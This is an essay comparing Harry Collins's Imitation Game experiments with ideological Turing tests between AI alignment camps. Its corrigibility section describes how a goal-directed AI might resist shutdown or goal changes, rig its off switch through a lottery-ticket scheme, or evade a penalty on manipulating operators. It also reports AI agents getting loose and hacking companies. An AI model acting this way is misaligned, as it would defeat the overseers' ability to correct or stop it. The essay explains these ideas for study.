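# Imitation Games and Ideological Turing Tests between AI Alignment Camps

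## Claims of unteachable intuition and two ways to test understanding

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have formed camps based on their views of how hard the problem is and which work helps. Some members of one camp say that argument alone will not settle the disagreement, because their judgement rests on intuitions they cannot convey in words. Two kinds of test are relevant to this claim. In the Imitation Game, developed by the British sociologist Harry Collins, an outsider answers questions as though he belonged to a group, and a real member tries to detect the pretence. In an ideological Turing test, someone argues for the opposing side and tries to pass as one of its supporters. Both are modelled on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in conversation.

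The camp that appeals to intuition centers on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose best-known researchers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) repeated its central forecast that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Yudkowsky does not expect the field's progress to change this. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, he compared asking about it to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. MIRI bases its policy on this forecast. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that, of the governance scenarios MIRI compared, only a global halt to frontier development avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm.

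The opposing camp is less unified. It includes Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, and most of the alignment teams inside the large laboratories. Its members broadly treat alignment as a hard research problem that ordinary methods can make progress on. They train a system, look for the ways it misbehaves, fix them, and use today's models to help supervise the next ones. Few of them think the danger is small. Christiano argued against Yudkowsky for years that researchers would be able to learn from failures short of catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes, describes people who stay in the race less kindly, saying they want to "race to superintelligence 'safely'".

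By late 2026 the camps seemed to agree more about the danger than about the remedies. In November Christiano warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI and begun to hack other companies by July. After such incidents, MIRI noted, chief executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for a possible slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a second essay with the title "We Must Pace the Frontier" and listed what he wanted from legislation, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*. Pacing AI development still falls short of halting it, and behind the disagreement over remedies is the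 older question of whether work with present methods could ever make a superhuman system safe.

### A skill that talk does not pass on

Yudkowsky thinks able people who have read the same arguments still disagree about this partly because they differ in a skill, the security mindset. This is the habit of looking for the ways a system fails under pressure. He explained the idea in 2017 in two fictional dialogues between Amber, a donor and investor, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for him. He took the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, while Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he wrote down.

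In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral splits the mindset in two. The easier half is "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder half is distrusting one's own assumptions. When a computer has to check passwords, an ordinary paranoid worries that somebody will read the password file, so he encrypts it, hides the key, and perhaps encrypts the key as well. Even hiding seven keys in seven places would help little, because an attacker who can read the disk directly will probably find them all. Somebody with the full mindset dislikes depending on the file's secrecy and stores only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check what a user types against this scrambled form but cannot turn it back into the password.

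Yudkowsky steps out of character to apply this to AI. Someone had told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power very quickly while its programmers slept. He replied that nobody should have to guess, and that the builders should write code that suspends the system after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, so that the speed does not matter.

Coral doubts that explanation can transmit this way of thinking, which she calls "not entirely effable". A mathematician can explain why one route to a proof looks more promising than another, and the listener can follow every sentence without becoming a mathematician. When Amber asks how a talented person might train the deeper half, Coral suggests one exercise, which is to write down the facts on which a system's safety depends, in language free of hopes ("every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and not "nobody can guess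 the password"), and then ask whether you believe them. Coral's verdict on whether this works is "Maaaybe". In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber wants Coral to persuade Mr Topaz, the head of a company that builds trading drones, to be more cautious. Coral puts the odds against his project at a million to one, and thinks very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to one.

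Coral grants that practice greatly helps people who have the talent, but denies that telling people is enough or that intelligence guarantees the talent.

Coral's main evidence is that the Internet would be far more secure if the mindset came with general intelligence or programming ability. But Coral also says that security adds years to a novel project, and that for many products it is sensible to ship first and fix the bugs later. Firms in a hurry would produce an insecure Internet even if the mindset were common. Coral's other example is better evidence. Some websites require a capital letter and a punctuation mark, so they get "Password1!" where a long, easily remembered phrase would be stronger. A better rule would have taken these firms almost no extra time, so haste does not explain the bad one.

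Schneier's essay gives mixed evidence on whether the security mindset can be taught. He thought it far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than the mindset, but he offered that as speculation, and the essay was about a University of Washington course whose professor, Tadayoshi Kohno, was trying to teach it. One of Kohno's students noticed that she had got her car back from a dealership by giving only her last name. Schneier concluded that anyone can practise by looking at the world as an attacker would. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 security professionals for *The security mindset* and divided the mindset into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating how much the resulting flaws matter. They found that the three parts develop in different ways, which fits poorly with the idea of a single talent that people have or lack. However,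 their sample consisted of people who strongly identified as having the mindset, and if Yudkowsky is right, self-report is a poor guide to who has it.

Even if he is right, whether alignment needs the same skill is a separate question. Amber predicts that Mr Topaz would deny that building drones resembles building a secure operating system. Coral answers that a powerful AI would be a strong search through a huge number of possible states, and that any such search calls for the same caution because it finds the rare states that break the design.

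On this view, a critic can follow each step of MIRI's argument and still misjudge how likely a given safety plan is to fail, and he cannot find a better judge to consult. Coral borrows the investor Paul Graham's remark that most chief executives lack the taste to tell which designers have taste, and worries that the same holds for security. People with the security mindset notice when others lack it, but everyone else is persuaded by the consultant who talks soberly about risk. An outsider who reads both camps has the chief executive's problem. If MIRI's case does not convince him, the case may be weak or he may lack the skill to judge it, and he cannot find out which by rereading it. A group with only a shared conviction could dismiss its critics in the same way. In computer security, attackers eventually break badly made systems, which provides an outside check, but on MIRI's account nobody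 would survive the corresponding event in AI to learn from it.

### Reading, talking and doing

In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2015) describe a milder form of this difficulty, in which a clear exposition of a science leaves readers feeling that they understand it when they do not. As an example of what reading misses, they give a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber tied his claimed detections of gravitational waves to gamma-ray bursts. Specialists ignored the paper, but a newcomer in a library could not have known that, because specialists shared their knowledge of which papers to take seriously by talking to one another.

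Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, and written instructions would not keep a beginner upright. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. For example, a joiner with this expertise can hang a door and also work out how to hang one in a sagging frame. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's talk without the ability to do its work. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placed it between formal knowledge and bodily skill, and said that people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. A sports coach who never played the sport may have it.

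Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, a person who has talked with practitioners enough could match them in any test that uses language alone. They call the conjecture bold and admit that it is hard to prove or refute, because someone who fails may have had too little immersion and someone who passes may have picked up some of the practice along the way. Their reason for it is that talk is itself a practice and carries tacit knowledge, so a person can absorb over years of lunches with practitioners what a reader never gets from their essays.

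This is compatible with some of what Coral says. Collins and Evans don't think that conversation teaches people to ride bicycles or write secure code. But they hold that an interactional expert's technical judgements can be as good as a practitioner's, whereas Coral expects people without the mindset to misjudge even who has it. Coral is thinking of investors, though, not of somebody who has spent ten years among security professionals. A test could address whether ten years among MIRI's researchers would be enough for sound technical judgement.

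### Two tests

In the Imitation Game, a judge from a group questions a real member and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. In the late 1980s Collins ran these games with men pretending to be women. From 2004 he and Evans used them to look for interactional expertise, and Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. The pretender only has to talk, and Collins thought a person could learn everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without ever having ridden one. Passing is good evidence of interactional expertise, but he and Evans do not require a pass to count someone as having it. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of whole groups, so they provide little evidence about any one player.

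The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, offering to sit in a chat room with five liberal social scientists while liberal readers voted on who was the impostor. LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write, describes passing as a sign that someone deeply understands the opposing ideology. It distinguishes the test from steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an opponent's argument, whether or not the opponent would accept it. A player who improves on his opponents' reasons in an ideological Turing test risks being identified as the impostor.

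The two tests differ mainly in what the pretender has to learn. A sociologist who plays a physicist does not dispute physics but has not spent years among physicists, and the Imitation Game measures how much of their practice he has absorbed through conversation. Caplan already shares a profession with his five rivals, so he needs to learn only their beliefs and their reasons. A laboratory researcher who speaks for MIRI has both problems, since he rejects the conclusion and, if Yudkowsky is right, also lacks a habit of mind. Yudkowsky's own dialogue links the two problems when Amber compares amateurs who cannot imagine how anyone would break their cipher to partisans who cannot pass an ideological Turing test of the other party. Coral sees "a definite similarity" but is not sure that it is the same ability.

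### Four abilities, and an off switch

"Understanding MIRI" can mean at least four things: restating its view, answering new questions as someone who holds that view would, judging work by MIRI's standards, and producing new ideas that MIRI would recognise. The problem of shutting down an AI shows how much these differ. MIRI's researchers call an AI corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown.

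Restating the view means explaining why its holders expect an ordinary goal-directed AI not to be corrigible. The entry on corrigibility at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its makers changed its goal to collecting bottle caps, it would collect fewer stamps, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. It also has a reason to prevent them from switching it off, since it would then collect nothing.

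Answering new questions takes more than knowing the slogan. For example, a person who knows only the slogan will probably say that a corrigible AI should rebuild its shutdown button if somebody destroys it. The entry treats this kind of help as a stronger property and leaves it out of the main specification, because people may not want an AI that takes an active part in its own shutdown.

Suppose next that somebody proposes subtracting points from the AI's score whenever it manipulates its operators. Someone judging this by MIRI's standards would see that the rule has loopholes, and also that the AI still has the goals that manipulation would have served, so it will look for the nearest tactic the penalty misses. They would also see that its builders have made something that searches for ways to deceive them and are counting on the search to fail, which is the same mistake as the seven hidden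 keys.

Producing new ideas, the fourth ability, is the hardest. One scheme in the entry has the AI behave as if the chance that somebody will press the button were fixed, whatever it does, so that it has no reason to interfere. But the AI could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for somebody to press the button unless the ticket wins. If the fixed chance of a press is small, the AI will then treat a win as almost certain, so it will spend its effort on rigging the button in this way. Somebody with the fourth ability would find a flaw like this without having read about it, or would suggest a repair that MIRI's researchers counted as progress. Yudkowsky was asking for something of this kind in 2022, when he complained in "AGI Ruin" that nobody else had written his list of the reasons alignment was likely to fail.

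His claim about the security mindset mainly concerns judging and producing, whereas an hour in Caplan's chat room would mostly test restating and answering. A laboratory researcher who passed undetected would therefore not refute his claim, and one who could not restate the view would not confirm it, since ordinary misunderstanding would be enough to explain the failure.

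## The sociologist who answered as a gravitational-wave physicist

Harry Collins has played the Imitation Game himself twice, with specialists as the judges, and has published his mistakes. He didn't share the training or daily work of the people he imitated, so he had to learn about their field by reading and, above all, by talking to them.

### From interviews to arguments

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. They are so faint that physicists spent decades disputing whether anybody had detected one. Collins encountered the field in 1972, as a doctoral student in sociology, when the dispute was about Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who believed that waves from space were making his metal bars ring. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalls realising that he could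 not tell whether the scientists had a working detector, because they were still arguing about it themselves, and concluding that he had wasted his public funding. About twenty minutes later, he saw that he could instead ask how the scientists decided.

For a long time Collins had little contact with gravitational-wave physicists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) counts eight interviews in 1972 and fourteen more in 1975 and 1976. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He travelled to nearly all their conferences and workshops and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He still could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

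A transcript from 2000 of a heated argument between Collins and Barry Barish gives some idea of what Collins could do. Barish was the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Such a detector, called an interferometer, sends laser light down two arms and compares the returning beams to see whether a passing wave has changed the arms' lengths. Collins had taken up the case of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who thought the project should do more basic research on noise with its 40-metre prototype before building the big machines. Barish replied that the prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

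At this point the argument seemed to be over, and Collins, in his notes on the transcript, asked readers of his book to work out what he should say next. If they could not, he told them, they had less interactional expertise than he did. He himself asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up more light in the arms. It had not, and the big detector would need more light, so he asked whether the new arrangement could bring in noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it could, but called this technical noise, which he said was boring, hard work and different from fundamental noise.

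Collins had to answer an objection on the spot from a man with every reason to catch him out, and Barish took his reply seriously. Collins did not win the argument, and he had taken his position from Spero. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call that attempt futile. He could argue one side of a physicists' dispute, but he had not learned to contribute to the physics.

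### Seven questions by email

Collins took the first test in about 2005 and describes it in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016). A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions and sent them through a go-between to Collins and to another specialist. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

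In the blog post *Another hoax in physics?*, Rivelles (2006) quotes three of the questions. One asked whether a bar detector keeps ringing after a burst of waves has passed, and whether the mirrors of an interferometer keep swinging. The bar does, but the mirrors do not at the frequencies that matter, because they hang almost freely. Another asked whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if the two end mirrors carried opposite electric charges. A player can answer either question without algebra, but needs to understand how the instrument works.

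Researchers who run Imitation Games reduce the guesses to an identification ratio. They subtract the wrong guesses from the right ones and divide by all the guesses, counting "don't know" as a guess. Zero means the judges did no better than chance, and 1 means every judge found the pretender. For Collins the sum is:

(0 − 2) / 9 = −0.22

The ratio is negative because the only judges who made a guess were wrong. A panel with three right guesses, five wrong ones and one "don't know" would also score −0.22, despite being much more confident and mostly mistaken, so the raw counts are worth keeping.

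Nine judges cannot establish much. Two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time, so the two who picked Collins are no evidence that he was more convincing than the real physicist. The seven undecided judges are better evidence that he was hard to spot. But even if 28 per cent of all specialists could have unmasked him, a panel of nine would have included none of them about one time in twenty. The judges also all read the same answers by the same two people, so if the real physicist had answered carelessly, he would have misled all nine.

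Sources disagree on the counts. Rivelles reports that seven physicists chose Collins, one chose correctly and one was undecided, which would make the ratio −0.67. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a summary of the report in *Nature*, gives the same counts as Collins, so Rivelles probably got the numbers wrong. He also mentions a second panel of eight judges, mostly from the humanities, five of whom found the real physicist while two chose Collins. It would be surprising if people who knew less physics did better, and this result could be chance, since seven people guessing at random would get at least five right nearly a quarter of the time.

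The organisers also made the test easier for an outsider. According to Collins and Evans, they banned mathematical questions, removed obvious signs of style from the dialogues, and had the judges consider only the substance of the answers. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who a player's doctoral supervisor was and what he wore. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to test whether someone understands the talk of a field, since a question about a supervisor's clothes would expose a sociologist who understood all of it.

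The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. According to *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, they argue that physicists do not use mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, and that many do not need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field, having done physics, would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

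Alan Sokal, a physicist known for getting a sham paper into a humanities journal, was more generous but had a similar reservation. Collins's *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science* quotes the *Nature* report, in which Sokal said he was struck by Collins's skills in physics. Sokal added that anyone explaining how cultural and scientific factors together shape a science would need to know the field almost as well as its researchers do.

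### Eight questions, ten years later

By 2015 Collins had cut his attendance to about one meeting a year and suspected that his expertise was fading. He asked Sathyprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff, for eight new questions, and this time he added people for comparison. They were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work on the subject. Markers saw all 72 answers in random order and gave each one 4 points for "knows GW physics", 3 for "understands", 2 for "unconvincing" or 1 for "does not know GW physics". Each player's maximum score was 32.

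| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

When specialists marked the answers, Collins scored within two points of the specialists and six points above the other physicists. Those physicists averaged 2.4 points an answer, a little better than "unconvincing", though they worked down the corridor from the experts. The best of them told Collins that his own answers had relied on seminars, popular articles, and papers he had read for peer review and policy committees. This counts against the Physics World reviewer, because a physicist from a neighbouring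 field who had sat on such committees understood the subject less well than the sociologist did. It does not settle the matter, because a referee may also have to check a calculation, which Collins could not do.

The ordinary social scientists gave every group between 17 and 20 points. They could not tell an expert from someone who was guessing. Two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern marked the answers later and did little better. One scored everybody between 17 and 19. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. This puzzled Collins, who wondered whether differences in style had played a part.

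The groups were tiny, and Collins gives only their average scores, so one physicist's unusually good or bad performance might explain a two-point gap. The markers graded answers rather than trying to identify an impostor, so this test has no identification ratio to compare with the earlier one.

Collins learned most from his own marking. He had given the specialists only 23 points and himself 28, and went back to find out why. One question asked which sources of noise would be reduced by putting the Einstein Telescope, a future detector, underground and keeping it very cold, as its designers plan to do. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors. He believed that wind caused most of them by changing the density of the air, and that a shallow site would be enough to avoid this. The specialists'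 answers therefore looked wrong to him, and he marked them down.

After many inquiries he found that he was the one who was wrong. His account had been correct ten years earlier, when he was still close to the field. Physicists had since found that the wind had little effect, and that the serious problem was the tiny ripples that seismic noise sends across the earth's surface. A detector has to be much deeper to escape those ripples, and few physicists were planning to build one that deep, since there are other ways to compensate.

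Someone who had only read magazine articles would probably have had no opinion about gravity gradients. Collins had a specialist's opinion from about 2000, and he trusted it enough to mark down the specialists of 2015. He needed other people to tell him it was out of date. He and Evans had predicted something like this, arguing that a person who speaks a field's language without doing its work will lose it or start to distort it unless he keeps talking to those who do the work. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, he says that immersion in the specialists' talk is the only way to keep up. A critic who learned MIRI's views thoroughly in 2017 and then stopped talking to its researchers could make the same mistake just as confidently.

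He did not think his mistakes did much damage. He had also been wrong about how a detector's performance at low frequencies affects what it can measure about a source, but he thought a short conversation would have corrected him on any of these technical points.

### Knowing whom to ignore

Collins thought another loss, that of domain-specific discrimination, was much harder to repair. Collins and Weinel (2011), in *Transmuted Expertise*, gave that name to technical experts' skill at judging one another. It means knowing which colleagues and papers in a field to take seriously, and depends on knowing the people as well as the physics.

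The standard example is a 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts by Weber and B. Radak. They compared pulses that a 3,600-kilogram aluminium bar had recorded in 1991 and 1992 with 80 bursts that a NASA satellite had seen. If they were right, the paper deserved a Nobel Prize. *Multimessenger Research before GW170817* (2019), a history of such searches, calls the paper's method "irreproachable" and notes how seldom other scientists cited it. Weber's claims had lost their credibility in about 1975, and when Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s, he could not find anyone else who had read the paper.

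Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, tried to find out whether an outsider could have known this from the paper itself. Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, where physicists post their papers before publication. Its software flags suspicious submissions by comparing their vocabulary and style with those of established research communities. In the year to July 2015 it flagged 88 per cent of the physics papers that the human moderators went on to reject. It did not flag Weber's paper. The software looks for writing that does not resemble physics, so it was unlikely to catch a real physicist whose claims other physicists did not believe. A careful human reader might do better. Collins and his co-authors admit that such a reader could learn, for instance, that gravitational-wave physicists do not think highly of the journal.

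They also give the example of Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, who in 1999 told members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug used against HIV. Such papers existed, some by scientists who had once led the field, but specialists had stopped taking the papers seriously. By one estimate, the policy that followed caused 10,000 deaths.

Richard Garwin, Weber's most influential critic in the 1970s, did not accept this picture of how science works. He told Collins in 2001 that science advances through better instruments and published results, "Not through gossip". The 1996 paper seems to count against him, since it was a published result that nobody read, but the physicists who ignored it were relying on an argument that Garwin and others had already had with Weber, largely in print. On that reading, a patient outsider could look up their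 reasons for ignoring it. Collins would answer that theory and experiment alone do not settle such disputes, and that judgements about people help to end them. The same disagreement applies to MIRI. If its researchers dismiss a proposal because they have seen that kind of proposal fail before, they can say so and a critic can check. If they are also relying on years of knowing whose judgement to trust, the critic will have trouble getting that knowledge from their essays.

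Weber's colleagues seem to have been right about him. According to *Selected topics on* (2025), a paper on gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves, detectors cooled to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero ran from 1996 to 2013 without finding any of the signals he reported. The paper attributes his signals to faulty statistics.

Collins noticed that he was losing his ability to discriminate among physicists in September 2015, when LIGO's detectors registered the first gravitational wave that the field accepted. The 104 physicists' emails he kept from the first two days came from 45 senders, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He guessed that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. When he told one physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps not so weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the man who had made it and could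 not tell how seriously to take him. He thought a few phone calls would repair his knowledge of the physics, but it takes years to learn the abilities and biases of a whole community.

Neither of Collins's tests could have measured whether he knew which physicists to take seriously. Both hid the names of the people who wrote the answers, as a fair test must, but judging colleagues requires knowing who they are. Gravitational-wave physicists also largely agreed about Weber, so Collins had only one verdict to learn. Alignment researchers don't agree on such judgments, so someone who wanted to pass in both camps would have to learn whom each camp takes seriously.

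## Imitation Games with colour-blind, blind and other players

Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but small panels judged him on a single subject, and he may just be unusually good at picking up physics. To test whether talk alone can make other people this fluent, he and Robert Evans needed groups who had heard another group's talk for years without sharing its practices. Few volunteers would spend ten years among physicists, so the two sociologists looked for people whose ordinary lives had already put them in that position.

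### Colour and pitch

The games began in 2004 with colour-blind people. In an interview that Anecdote's *Expertise* quotes, Collins says he picked them because "they've spent their whole lives immersed in a community talking about color". Someone who cannot tell red from green has still joined in conversations about ripe tomatoes and clashing ties since childhood. By contrast, most people with normal vision know a few colour-blind people at best, and never hear them talk to each other about what they see.

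This difference gives two opposite predictions. In the first game, a judge with normal vision questions two hidden players, one with normal vision and one who is colour-blind and pretends not to be. If a lifetime of talking with people who see colour is enough to pass as one of them, the judge can only guess, and the identification ratio should be close to zero. In the second game, the judge and the honest player are colour-blind, and the pretender has normal vision. The pretender sees more than the judge does but has not lived among colour-blind people, so the judge should identify the pretender and the ratio should be well above zero.

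The experiment needs both halves because a ratio of zero is hard to interpret alone. It could mean that the pretenders are fluent or that the judges asked weak questions. If judges catch pretenders in one half, that shows the game can detect at least some pretenders. But the two halves have different judges, and colour-blind judges might ask better questions because they have often had to think about how their sight differs from other people's, while people with normal vision rarely have to think about theirs.

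People with perfect pitch can name a note without hearing another for comparison. They are a small minority, and most other people have spent little time listening to them discuss it. By the same reasoning, someone without perfect pitch who claims to have it should give himself away.

The results matched the predictions. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could distinguish people who were not well socialised in it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) puts the colour result more bluntly, saying that people cannot tell from a conversation about colour who is colour-blind.

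"Could not distinguish" means that the judges failed to find a difference, so the finding depends on how many games the experimenters ran and how good the questions were. The finding also covers only what people can do in words. A judge who handed both players two balls of wool and asked which was green would have caught many of the pretenders immediately.

An older experiment also makes it less obvious that living alongside a group is enough. In the late 1980s Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women. Collins and Evans later blamed a crude design and the fact that both sexes are quite good at the pretence. In their improved version of the game, male and female judges both found the pretender more often than chance, even though men and women usually spend their lives in each other's company. Collins and Evans say that this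 immersion lasts a lifetime but is not as deep as that of a blind person among the sighted.

### Blind players

When Collins and Evans began testing blind players in 2007, they did not really believe that people could learn so much through talk. They wanted to find the point at which talk failed, expected to find it in these tests, and were surprised when they did not.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) describe these games in *The Modified Imitation Game*. The judge and the two players sat apart and exchanged text messages without knowing who the others were. The judge made up the questions, usually six to eight in such games, then said which player they thought was pretending, how sure they were, and why.

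Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, says that the experimenters told sighted judges to ask about things a blind player could not have encountered before losing his sight. A judge might ask, for example, roughly how far over the line a tennis ball must land for the umpire to be sure it is out. The answer isn't in the rules of tennis, but someone who has listened to years of commentary might know it. Sighted judges found it very hard to spot players who had been blind from their early years, while blind judges had much less trouble spotting sighted pretenders. Collins calls the contrast stark but adds that none of this proves his case.

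Some people in these games played more than one role, so a player who had answered honestly in one game could use what he had learned when he judged another. Arsal and colleagues point out that the original analysis still treated every guess as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

Arsal and colleagues ran a test with separate people in each role. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a street at a junction with traffic lights and to think aloud. Each did this twice, once honestly and once posing as a member of the other group. The researchers then gave the 32 transcripts, one at a time, to 221 judges, who had to say whether each was genuine. The judges included blind people, sighted students and mobility specialists, who are sighted professionals trained to teach blind people to get about.

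The table gives the judges' sensitivity, which measures how well they told genuine accounts from fakes. Zero means they did no better than guessing. The percentages are calculated from the sensitivity and show how often a judge would be right if he did not favour either answer.

| Judges | Sighted people posing as blind | Blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
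| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 sighted students | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Blind judges were best at catching sighted pretenders, as expected. Sighted students also caught blind pretenders well above chance, although Arsal and colleagues had predicted from the earlier games that they would not. The gap between the two groups of judges is much smaller than in the earlier games, and their margins of error overlap.

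The design may explain part of this. The blind players' honest accounts averaged 338 words and the sighted players' imitations of them only 184, so trusting the longer accounts could have helped a judge. The sighted players were also about twenty years younger on average, and the blind players always gave their honest account first. Length does not explain the surprising result, though, since honest sighted accounts averaged 85 words and blind imitations 77. The judges also had no special advantage, because they could not ask follow-up questions. The pretenders had the extra difficulty that nobody asked them anything specific, so they had to guess what a sighted person would think worth mentioning.

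Arsal and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pretender face different tasks, because a sighted person can close his eyes and get some idea of blindness, while a person blind from birth has never seen anything. Another possible explanation is that sighted people rarely tell each other how they cross a road, so a blind person has little talk to learn from. Collins accepts that people can't learn to understand a practice through talk if nobody talks about it, and gives the example of soldiers who won't speak of the front line to people who haven't been there. This would reconcile his view with the street-crossing result, but the same defence could excuse almost any failure unless somebody checks beforehand how much people talk about the practice.

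The mobility specialists are the closest parallel in this experiment to Collins among the physicists. They had worked with blind people for an average of 13 years, but were only slightly better than students at spotting a sighted person posing as blind, and the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that working with a group may not be enough to understand it. However, the specialists only acted as judges, and they might have done well as pretenders.

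Other evidence suggests that blind people learn a lot about the visible world from language. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports an experiment in which Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people on several kinds of knowledge about colour. The blind participants had a rich understanding of colour that went beyond facts such as bananas being yellow. They were answering as themselves, so their success does not show that they could fool a sighted judge.

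### Religion, sexuality and the problem of small numbers

Evans used the game in a course on research methods, which led to games about sexuality and about religion, with Christians and non-Christians as the two groups. In 2011 the European Research Council gave the project a five-year grant of €2,260,083 to compare societies this way. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), eight universities had joined, including Palermo, Granada, Uppsala and Aarhus, and the main studies were to start that October. Times Higher Education's *Imitation of life* lists questions the game might answer, such as whether black people who have always lived in "a white world" pass for white more easily than white people pass for black, and whether straight people's understanding of what it means to be gay varies with age, class or place.

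Christians and atheists are closer to alignment camps than colour-blind and colour-sighted people are, because they can disagree about whether the other's beliefs are true and may have a low opinion of the other's reasons. The games still test something different from a debate, because a judge can ask about upbringing and experience as well as doctrine. For example, one judge asked a straight man posing as gay what it was like to come out to his parents.

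The Cardiff team planned many extra runs at home to learn how many games they needed before the identification ratio stabilised across repetitions. A single game is nearly worthless as evidence. Reisz (2017), in *The imitation game*, describes visiting Cardiff about a decade earlier to judge a game between a man and a woman who posed as a man. After typing in a few questions, he confidently identified the wrong player as the man.

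A recent experiment shows how little a few dozen games can settle. In *Who are you?* (2026), players impersonated a particular individual instead of a member of a group, and the judges found the real person in 17 of 30 games. This identification ratio of 0.13 is easily compatible with guessing, but also with judges who are right nearly three times in four. If they really are right 57 per cent of the time, it would take about 440 games to have a four-in-five chance of showing that they do better than guessing. Judges reported 86 per cent confidence on average when they were right and still 72 per cent when they were wrong, so Reisz's experience was not unusual.

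The same arithmetic applies to every claim that pretenders are "indistinguishable" from the people they imitate. A small experiment will usually miss a small difference, which helps a sociologist who hopes the pretenders will pass. A test between alignment camps would have trouble finding 440 players, let alone running 440 games with qualified judges.

### The separation principle and the strong interactional hypothesis

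Collins and Evans built the games around two claims, which they had reached partly by reading Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" for the shared ways of acting and talking that give a group's words their meaning. The first claim, which Collins and Evans call the separation principle, is that the contributions of language and practice to a form of life can be separated, both in analysis and in experiments. A group needs both language and practice, since nobody would have a language of tennis if nobody played it. The second claim is that an individual can come to understand a form of life completely just by being immersed in the group's talk, even if he never joins in the practices. By understanding they mean what a person can show in conversation or under questioning.

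Collins illustrated the idea in 1996 with Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could speak. In his view, this was because the lion's friends also had lions' bodies and interests. A lion cub capable of speech and raised among people would learn to talk about chairs, even though its legs were unsuited to sitting on one.

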